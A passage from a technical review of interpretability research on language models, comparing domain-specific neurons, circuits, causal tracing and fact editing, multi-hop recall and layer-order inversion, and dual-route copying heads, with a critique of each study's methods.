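Attribution patching estimates the effect of an intervention using only the first term of a Taylor expansion. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding the second term as a correction. The error can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components, and the estimates explained only 27% of the variation. Researchers therefore still need to intervene on the selected neurons, as Han and colleagues did.

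### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks in four domains, each based on a human brain network: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using only questions for which the model answered both versions correctly. For each task they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

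The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one of them. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

In the ablation, neurons selected for one task were tested on another. As the model answered each question, the activations of those neurons were replaced with the ones they would have had on the alternative version of that question. If the neurons carry relevant information, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they didn't.

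| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average of 25.9% depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 pairings within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1%. For social reasoning, the difference between the last two columns isn't statistically significant.

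Language and reasoning show the double dissociation that was missing before. Removing the neurons for either one barely affected the other. In an example from Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat ages a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Removing its physical reasoning neurons instead led it to write grammatical sentences that reached the wrong conclusions.

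They also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap without using the domain labels, then compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index. This looks at every pair of tasks and counts how often two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

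The index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.78. The algorithm wasn't given the tasks' domains, but Han and colleagues set the number of groups to four, so the result doesn't show that four is the right number. Many of the tasks also haven't been tested in people, so they assigned those tasks to domains according to what researchers generally believe about each brain network.

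The separation is clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. For the top 0.05%, overlap was 5.4 times higher within domains than across them, but for the top 5% it was only 1.4 times higher. The models seem to combine small specialised groups of neurons with a much larger shared group.

### Testing other explanations for the four groups

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Social questions mention people and feelings, for example, and physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the grouping using only the wording of the prompts:

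| What the grouping used | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (vectors for the meaning of a whole prompt) | 0.39 |
| Word vectors | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than their similarity in wording would predict. Controlling for sentence embeddings reduced this extra overlap the most, so similarity in meaning explains part of it but not all.

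As another control, they ran the procedure on GPT-2 small. It answered both versions correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but at most 9% of the time in the other three domains, mainly because it gave the same answer to both versions. GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't clearly separate those three from each other. The questions and the method therefore don't automatically produce the four groups.

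Results from GPT-2 can't rule out every shortcut, though. If a model gives the same answer to both versions, the method has few relevant differences to find. A larger model might solve the tasks and still share neurons between them for superficial reasons. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and several arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use digits or words. Han and colleagues also measured neurons just before the answer, where some may just make numbers more likely as output. Putting social questions into the physical template, or asking for numerical answers to them, would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

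### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How the units were chosen | Intervention | Effect on social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Response to 20 stories | 1% of residual stream units set to zero | Larger than for random units in 4 of 10 models |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Response to 20 stories | 1% of residual stream units set to zero | No reliable difference from controls |
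| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Response to 1,400 new stimuli | Up to 1% of residual stream units set to zero | Slightly larger than for the least responsive units |
| Han and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer | 0.1% of MLP neurons given misleading activations | 7.9% within the domain, 2.0% outside it |

Model size can't explain much of the disagreement with Jamaa and colleagues, because four of the six models that Han and colleagues used, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, were also in the earlier study. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference between smaller and larger models.

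The choice of units probably matters more. A localizer finds units that respond to a contrast, while attribution patching looks for neurons that respond and also affect the answer. The units also differ in kind. Every component before a given layer can write to the same number in the residual stream, so setting that number to zero may erase several unrelated pieces of information. An MLP neuron has a narrower role because it adds one fixed vector in varying amounts.

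The size of the effect also depends on the type of intervention. When Han and colleagues repeated their ablations on Qwen2.5-32B with activations set to zero, removing social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 1.5%, compared with 5.6% when the activations were misleading. For formal reasoning, the drop was 6.2% instead of 32.9%. The losses were still larger within a domain than outside it, but an effect of 1.5% would be easy to miss with the noisier benchmarks that Jamaa and colleagues used.

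More stimuli may help, but the small effects that Tsvilodub and colleagues found suggest that adding stimuli isn't enough. The test questions also differed. Jamaa and colleagues used 20 localizer stories to find the units, then tested them on established benchmarks with long narratives and made the models write out their answers. Han and colleagues found a group of neurons with one short task and tested it on another with a similar design, which is a less demanding test.

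To separate these explanations, researchers could select one group of units by their response and another by their estimated effect, in the same models. They could then set each group's activations to zero and, in a separate run, replace them with misleading ones, using the same test questions each time. If neither intervention harmed performance more when applied to the units chosen by response than when applied to control units, the localizer would be at fault.

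### Shared components and shared effects

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead of using localizers. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that can perform a task when all the other connections carry misleading information. They compared formal language skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or identifying an indirect object. They studied ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their version of attribution patching calculates the derivative at several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error from assuming a straight-line relationship.

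They measured how well a circuit works on its own by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the whole model's score, $m_C$ is the circuit's score and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when the whole model receives the misleading input. If these are 4, 2.8 and −4, then $F = 6.8/8 = 0.85$, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required.

If models had a single language network like the brain's, circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 among formal circuits and 0.11 between formal and functional circuits, so by this measure the models have hardly any separate language network.

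But the formal and functional circuits looked more distinct when Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task. Between the two groups, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. These values are low, but clustering based on them separated formal from functional tasks. Two circuits can differ in most of their connections but share a few that matter a great deal, and a count of shared connections would miss the importance of those few.

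Every circuit also included every MLP layer. A localizer keeps only what differs between two conditions, so it would tend to miss these shared layers. Even if a model has specialised neurons for arithmetic, it can't do arithmetic with those neurons alone.

### Specialised groups in the same layers

The best evidence in these studies is for modules that specialise by subject area. In the six models Han and colleagues tested, the neurons for the four domains were mostly different but were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Dividing those models by depth would therefore not separate arithmetic from social reasoning. Dividing them by subject area also doesn't show what happens within each area. For example, a group of neurons that matters for arithmetic could help the model read the numbers, recall a sum, calculate or write the result, and overlap between arithmetic tasks doesn't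 distinguish these steps.

Han and colleagues propose that the model first parses the text and then passes the result to its reasoning systems, because only the language neurons had a substantial presence in early layers. This is reasonable, but their ablations offer little support for it. If reasoning depended on the output of those language neurons, removing them should have damaged reasoning, yet the other domains lost less than 0.5% of their accuracy.

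The parsing might depend on neurons that the method missed. The language tasks mostly test grammar and word forms rather than understanding of a described situation. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so they would have missed any that parse the text at earlier positions. To test the proposed order, they could disturb the early language neurons at every position and check whether the reasoning neurons' activations change. They could then restore the reasoning neurons' normal activations while the language neurons stay disturbed. If the correct answer returned, that would be evidence that reasoning uses what the language neurons produce.

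## Tracing facts through the layers

Questions about stored facts test the order of processing more directly than comparisons between subject areas do. Researchers know that a model must retrieve "Seattle" to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", so they can look for it in each layer and intervene where they find it. If a question chains two facts and the model handles them in sequence, the intermediate fact should appear in an earlier layer than the answer.

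### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

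The results are averages over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

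Meng and colleagues inferred that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact and that the order of these layers hardly matters. Lad and colleagues later found that models tolerate swaps among these layers, which fits the conjecture. On this account, recall comes before copying, but the steps within recall have no fixed order.

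To test the idea, they treated one MLP matrix $W$ as a lookup table, with a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for a new fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, finds a new matrix that satisfies

$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

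### Enriching the subject, then extracting one fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the last position in the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, they stopped that position from attending to chosen earlier positions across a band of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation (such as "is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The relation's effect still peaked at earlier layers than the subject's when the two changed places in the sentence.

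They describe three steps:

- **Enrich the subject.** At the end of "Iron Man", the activation comes to encode associated words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling early MLP layers reduced the share of such words among the top 50 by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.
- **Carry the relation.** Information about what the prompt asks for reaches the last position.
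- **Extract the attribute.** Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to select one fact about the subject.

In GPT-2 XL, the top token in an attention layer's output matched the model's final answer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When attention extracted an answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention was selecting a fact rather than passing on the most prominent one.

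This gives some support to putting recall first, because the model retrieves many facts about Beats Music before it uses the words "is owned by" to pick one. The name alone is enough to cue recall. The selection is harder to classify. It could count as identification, reasoning or more recall, and the measurements would be the same whichever label we chose.

Recall also doesn't happen in a single location. Geva and colleagues found that an attention head's own weights encoded the link between subject and answer for 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers were important in GPT-based models but attention was more important in models based on Qwen, so a "recall layer" in one model family may not have a counterpart in another.

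### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could overwrite the fact at those layers. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between the two was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

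Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But this high success is also a problem for Meng and colleagues, because it means ROME works even at layers where tracing finds almost nothing. This is probably because an edited layer can add a strong signal for "Paris" to the residual stream, no matter where "Seattle" would have come from. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the original fact in that layer.

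Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer after noise had been added to the subject. Tracing somewhat predicted success on this task, though the choice of layer still mattered far more. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find where activations carry information, but it doesn't show which weights to edit.

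### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai and colleagues also complicated the account. They calculated how many points each attention head adds directly to the score of each possible answer, and split this between what the head reads from the subject and what it reads from the relation. A head is a subject head if the subject's share of its contribution to the right answer is, on average, more than ten times the relation's share. It is a relation head if the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head if the ratio falls in between.

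Subject heads retrieve facts whether or not the prompt asks for them. One adds to the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many countries regardless of the subject, and so do the MLP layers at the last position. These invented scores show how such contributions could complete "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
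|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **3.0** | **3.5** |

The subject heads alone favour Rome, and the relation heads alone favour Spain. Together they favour Italy, which is the only answer that fits both the subject and the relation. If these were the only three options, the softmax would give Italy

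$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{3}+e^{3.5}} \approx 88\%$$

compared with 36% from the subject heads alone.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive only if its components differ in which wrong answers they boost, so two copies of the same head wouldn't count. They give the simpler example of a hypothetical model that identifies multiples of six. It adds one point if the number is divisible by two and another if it is divisible by three, then answers yes if the total exceeds 1.5.

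The heads' contributions are added together, so their order doesn't change the total. Subject heads need the enriched subject, so enrichment has to come first, but after that the subject and relation heads could act in either order or at once. This also affects how to read logit lens results. If the subject heads in the table act first, Rome leads at 2.5 to 2. Once the relation heads have acted, Italy leads at 3.5 to 2.5. "Italy" would seem to appear at the relation heads' layer, although those heads use no information about the Colosseum.

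More recent evidence suggests that parallel contributions are common in recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how information about time in a prompt affects the fact a model retrieves. It found two routes that together accounted for 69 to 90% of the full effect, depending on the model. The gains from each route alone added up to approximately the gain from both.

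### One hop after another

A question that chains facts should need a sequence even if recalling a single fact doesn't. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can find John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the facts. The hop-by-hop hypothesis is that models do this in order:

$$e_1 = F_0(e_0, r_0), \qquad e_2 = F_1(e_1, r_1)$$

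Here $e_0$ is "Imagine", $r_0$ is "performer", $e_1$ is Lennon, $r_1$ is "spouse" and $e_2$ is Ono. Each function $F$ has its own group of layers, and the group for $F_0$ comes first.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this on six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. From a dataset of 82,020 two-hop questions, they removed those that a model could answer without being told the song, or without the word "performer", since it might be guessing or using a shortcut. They then used Patchscopes, which generates text from an activation, to find the first layer at which each entity was decodable. These are the averages for the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, with the share of questions in which they found the entity at all:

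| Questions | Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | Layer 8.9 (46%) | Layer 13.5 (74%) |
| Answered wrongly, though the model knew both facts | Layer 11.9 (46%) | Layer 17.2 (40%) |

The hypothesis predicts this order, and the bridge appears in later layers when the model fails. But for more than half of the questions that the model answered correctly, Patchscopes didn't find the bridge. It may have missed the bridge, or the model may have reached the answer without it.

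Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes resolve the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop. So they took an activation from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, so that it passed through the middle layers again. For 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, doing this with at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of these corrections could be due to chance.

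Looped models run the same layers several times, which is a cleaner way to add depth. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tested two of them on questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", with the necessary facts in the prompt. After one pass through the layers, both models answered nearly every one-hop question but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-hop ones. Chaining facts seems to need more depth than finding a single fact, even when nothing has to be recalled from training.

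The order can also vary between questions with almost the same wording. *MicroLens* (2026) tested the Dallas sentence and similar prompts about other cities on a small Gemma model. For American cities, the state became readable before its capital in 92% of cases, with the state at a median layer of 23 out of 34 and the capital at 27. For cities elsewhere, where the chain goes through a country, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases. A memorised link from the city straight to the capital would produce this pattern.

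### Layer-order inversion

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested longer chains. They gave Llama 3-8B and GPT-J questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions that lists every intermediate fact. Their main analysis includes only questions for which a model got both the whole chain and each separate fact right. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject, where the first bridge should appear, and at the last token of the question.

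| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 609 | Layer 4.61 | Layer 10.11 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 330 | Layer 4.08 | Layer 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 275 | Layer 5.61 | Layer 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | Layer 4.35 | Layer 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | Layer 3.60 | Layer 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | Layer 5.37 | Layer 9.47 |

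On four-hop questions in Llama 3-8B, the final answer was decodable more than a layer before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A strict hop-by-hop process can't produce it, because such a process must find each bridge before the answer. On two-hop questions, the bridge came before the answer on average, which may be why earlier studies, most of them limited to two hops, didn't find the inversion.

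The inversion isn't general. GPT-J's final answer came after the first bridge at every length, although its four-hop average rests on at most 42 questions. Liu and colleagues also find that within the last token, final answers appear before bridges on three- and four-hop questions in both models. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because the model may already have found the bridge at the subject and used it without first copying it to the last token.

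Averages can also mislead here if the bridge was decodable in one set of questions and the answer in another. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the two within each question for Llama 3-8B:

| Hops | Questions with both entities decodable | Answer strictly before first bridge | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 32–43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 39–53% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 61–77% |

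These figures make it unlikely that a few extreme cases caused the four-hop result. The answer also came first in more than a third of the two-hop questions, even though their average was normal. But the 116 four-hop questions are only 42% of those the model answered correctly, and the rest provide no evidence about the order.

### False matches in early layers

All the layers in the inverted result are very early, where Patchscopes is least reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce nearly random text there, and that random text will sometimes name a common country or city. They adopted the setup of Biran and colleagues, who inserted each activation at every layer of the second run and generated three texts each time. In a 32-layer model that makes 96 texts per activation, and one match is enough. If a random text has a 1% chance of naming a particular entity, the chance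 of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62\%$$

Even if each text had only a 0.1% chance of a false match, 38% of questions would have at least one in the first five layers. Common names would seem to emerge early and rare ones late. Longer chains might then show more inversions just because they end in common names more often.

To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of texts least similar to the question. When they applied this cutoff across the whole dataset, the four-hop gap in Llama 3-8B shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17, with the answer at 5.76 and the bridge at 5.93. When they applied it within each question, the gap was 0.78 layers. The answer still came at an earlier layer than the bridge in both cases, but a gap of 0.17 layers is too small to be strong evidence without an error estimate.

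A useful control would search the same texts for the answer to a different question of the same type. If the answer to one question is France and the answer to another is Brazil, "Brazil" should appear in the first question's texts only by chance. Subtracting this rate of false matches would show how much of the inversion remains.

### From decodable to used

Even if the answer really is present at layer 4, the model may not use it there. Liu and colleagues investigated this with a causal intervention that reverses Meng and colleagues' method. They ran the model normally, replaced one activation with its counterpart from a run with a noisy subject, and measured the loss:

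$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{normal}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{replaced}}(\text{answer})$$

where $i$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3-8B, it did much less damage than at the subject.

The two results are hard to combine because neither model clearly shows both. Llama 3-8B has the inversion between the last token and the subject, but its early activity at the last tokens matters relatively little. GPT-J depends more on that early activity but doesn't have the inversion. The intervention also replaces the entire activation, so it can't show that the early answer itself influences the output. Swapping only the answer's representation for another entity's would be a better test.

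Liu and colleagues propose that models recall facts both through successive layers and directly from the surrounding words, and that early recall of the answer acts as "an intuition-like signal". They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to question $x$ as a sum over possible paths $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

Suppose a hop-by-hop path has a weight of 0.6 and succeeds 72% of the time, and a direct path has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds 50% of the time. The overall success rate is $0.432 + 0.2 = 0.632$. If someone erased the first fact, the direct path would still contribute 0.2. This could explain why models sometimes answer a chained question correctly after losing its first fact.

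The idea of several routes is plausible, and Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut for Dallas. But the equation allows any order of hops if the weights can take any value. Liu and colleagues also use the framework to explain back-patching and chain-of-thought prompting, but the hop-by-hop account can explain back-patching too. Testing their framework would require estimating the weights from one set of interventions and using them to predict the results of another.

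### Evidence that the second hop uses the bridge

Other interventions show that models do use bridge entities on at least some questions. Lindsey and colleagues had swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *MicroLens* repeated the swap in the Gemma model at two tokens where the state was decodable, and it changed the answer only at "Dallas".

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found a similar split in edited models. A model trained to say that someone is now a citizen of Japan may state the new citizenship correctly, but still use the old country when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Repairing only the representation of the bridge, the entity that links the two facts (here, the country), restored the model's ability to combine them. In models with a readable new bridge, putting the old one back reduced success on chained questions from 51–53% to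 12–31%.

The effect also occurs with images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contained that country's capital. Changing the components related to the country while keeping the same image changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". In tests of 40 multi-hop cases, changing the country alone could change the final answer.

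*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) adds a useful control for finding the heads involved. It looks for heads that matter when the model has to work out the bridge, Australia, from "the capital of Rod Laver's nationality", but not when the question already mentions Australia. This excludes heads that matter for every question about capitals.

The second hop can't use Australia until the model has found it. Yet neither hop is obviously "reasoning", since the model recalls a country and then uses it as the cue to recall the capital. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found a pattern consistent with two rounds of retrieval in GPT-2 Large. For 100 two-hop questions, MLP layers mattered most at layers 0 to 10, with another cluster at 17 to 22. The paper's attribution scores show which layers matter but not what they do, so the second cluster might be a second act of recall or something else.

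### Separating recall from reasoning by depth

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compared the two abilities in Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models using linguistic puzzles, and concluded that early and middle layers mainly support recall while deeper ones support reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling the reasoning components caused a comparable drop in multi-step inference. This double dissociation is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different components, but it doesn't show that reasoning starts only after recall has produced its output.

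*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. It compared models' activations when they answered quickly and when they reasoned at length. The activations were similar in lower layers and diverged in higher ones, which it took to mean that knowledge is in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But small differences can accumulate as each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers might diverge without being specialised for reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) more cautiously treats the split as a hypothesis to test rather than a claim about strict locations.

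### Arithmetic, recall and loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated abilities by how widely a model uses parts of its weights, instead of by layer. They started from the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a particular direction. A direction that helps with many texts will have moderate curvature on all of them, while one that helps recite a single text may have very high curvature on that text and almost none elsewhere. With invented numbers for 1,000 texts:

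| Direction in the weights | Curvature on each text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Used by all texts | 1 on all 1,000 | 1 |
| Used to recite one text | 100 on one, 0 on 999 | 0.1 |

Averaging therefore reverses the usual association between memorisation and high curvature. Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and divided each MLP matrix into parts:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{estimated curvature of part } (i,j) = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

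The vectors $v_j$ and $u_i$ are directions in the matrix's inputs and in the gradients at its output, $C_{ij}$ is the size of each part, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the data vary along those directions. In layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two of the three MLP matrices. The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

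| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on arithmetic fell even further than accuracy on most factual recall. In one example, both versions of the model calculated that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original added these up to 260, but the edited model wrote the same steps and got 220. Accuracy also fell more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries.

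This grouping conflicts with some other researchers' labels. Ma and colleagues classified calculation as a higher-order function alongside logical reasoning, and Han and colleagues found that arithmetic shared neurons with logic and code. The findings could be compatible if a model uses shared neurons to set up a problem and narrower parts of its weights to get the numbers right. A person doing column addition also combines a general method with remembered sums, as in the ACT-R model of 36 + 23.

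Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the edited model forgot individual sums or lost a precise procedure for calculating them. Either could depend on directions that few texts use. Testing sums that are equally rare in the training data but differ in difficulty might help separate these explanations, because errors from forgetting should depend on how common a sum is, while errors from a damaged procedure should depend on how many steps the sum takes.

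The edit damaged recall and spared logic, but no edit did the reverse, so the result can't rule out that precise answers are just more fragile. The edit also changed only three neighbouring layers, so the difference between tasks didn't come from editing early layers for one and late layers for the other. Even within a single layer, an MLP matrix can contain some parts that matter for remembered facts and sums and others that matter for logic.

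## Psychological theories that predicted a specific mechanism

Some psychological theories predict which errors should follow which injury, or which word a person will probably remember next. Researchers who apply these theories to a language model can find out that the theories are wrong about the model, whereas labels like "recall" and "reasoning" are so broad that nearly any result can fit them. A specific theory is most useful if it makes a prediction that someone who knew only about transformers would not have made. It also matters which parts of the human theory researchers leave out, because evidence for the parts they use doesn't support the parts they leave out.

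### Two routes for reading a word

According to the dual-route theory, people read in two ways at once. One route converts letters into sounds piece by piece, and the other recognises a whole word and retrieves its meaning directly. In 1966 the psychologists Marshall and Newcombe described a man with a brain injury who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still access the meanings of words but not their individual letters, a condition psychologists call deep dyslexia.

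*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposed that language models copy text by two similar routes, with tokens in place of letters. Ordinary induction heads, which the paper calls token induction heads, copy one token at a time. Copying token by token can't easily explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the tokens don't correspond one to one. So the researchers looked for concept induction heads, which would copy a whole word's meaning at once.

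Their test uses words with several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies single tokens should raise the probability of "w". A head that copies the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax", one step later. They scored each head as follows:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add "w".
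2. Make a second prompt with different tokens in the first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Patch the head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the position just before "w".
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

The concept copying score averages this over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(c_2)\right]$$

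where $c_2$ is the second token of $c$. For the token copying score, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the very next token.

The experiments used two Llama models, plus OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Few heads had both a high token score and a high concept score. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. Single heads had tiny effects, though. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B scored about ten times higher than the next one, yet it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points.

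### Removing each set of heads

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages. The models saw a list of ten words and had to complete a second list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The paper mostly shows the results as curves rather than exact accuracies. In Llama-2-7B the pattern was:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
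|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Large drop | Little effect |

This is a double dissociation. Llama-3-8B behaved similarly, but in each of the other two models, one half of the pattern was less clear. In OLMo, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying, and in Pythia, removing token heads also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning. Pythia was trained on far less text, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may be partly fused.

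Removing 32 token heads also made the models paraphrase. When Llama-2-7B had to copy a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line. These errors resemble those seen in deep dyslexia, but they are individual examples rather than a measured rate, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because doing so caused paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether.

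Patching the outputs of 80 concept heads from one translation prompt into another tested what those heads carry. When the outputs came from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, a model translating from Japanese to Chinese produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads had nearly the opposite effect for some pairs of languages, changing the output language but not the meaning. Translation needs both kinds of head, but the reading theory has no counterpart for function vector heads.

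The theory predicted that ordinary words would survive damage to either route, and that damage to the token route would spare meaning. Both predictions held in Llama-2-7B. But researchers could have made them without knowing about dyslexia, because they already knew that information about a whole word collects at its last token. A head that copies from there was a reasonable guess, and translation needs something like it. Psychology's most distinctive contribution was probably the idea of looking for paraphrases.

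Irregular words are an important part of the human theory, but they have no counterpart in copying. The letter route mispronounces English words such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint", so people with damage to the whole-word route tend to get them wrong. A correct token-by-token copy is right for any word, so these experiments never tested what happens when the two routes disagree.

### When the routes disagree

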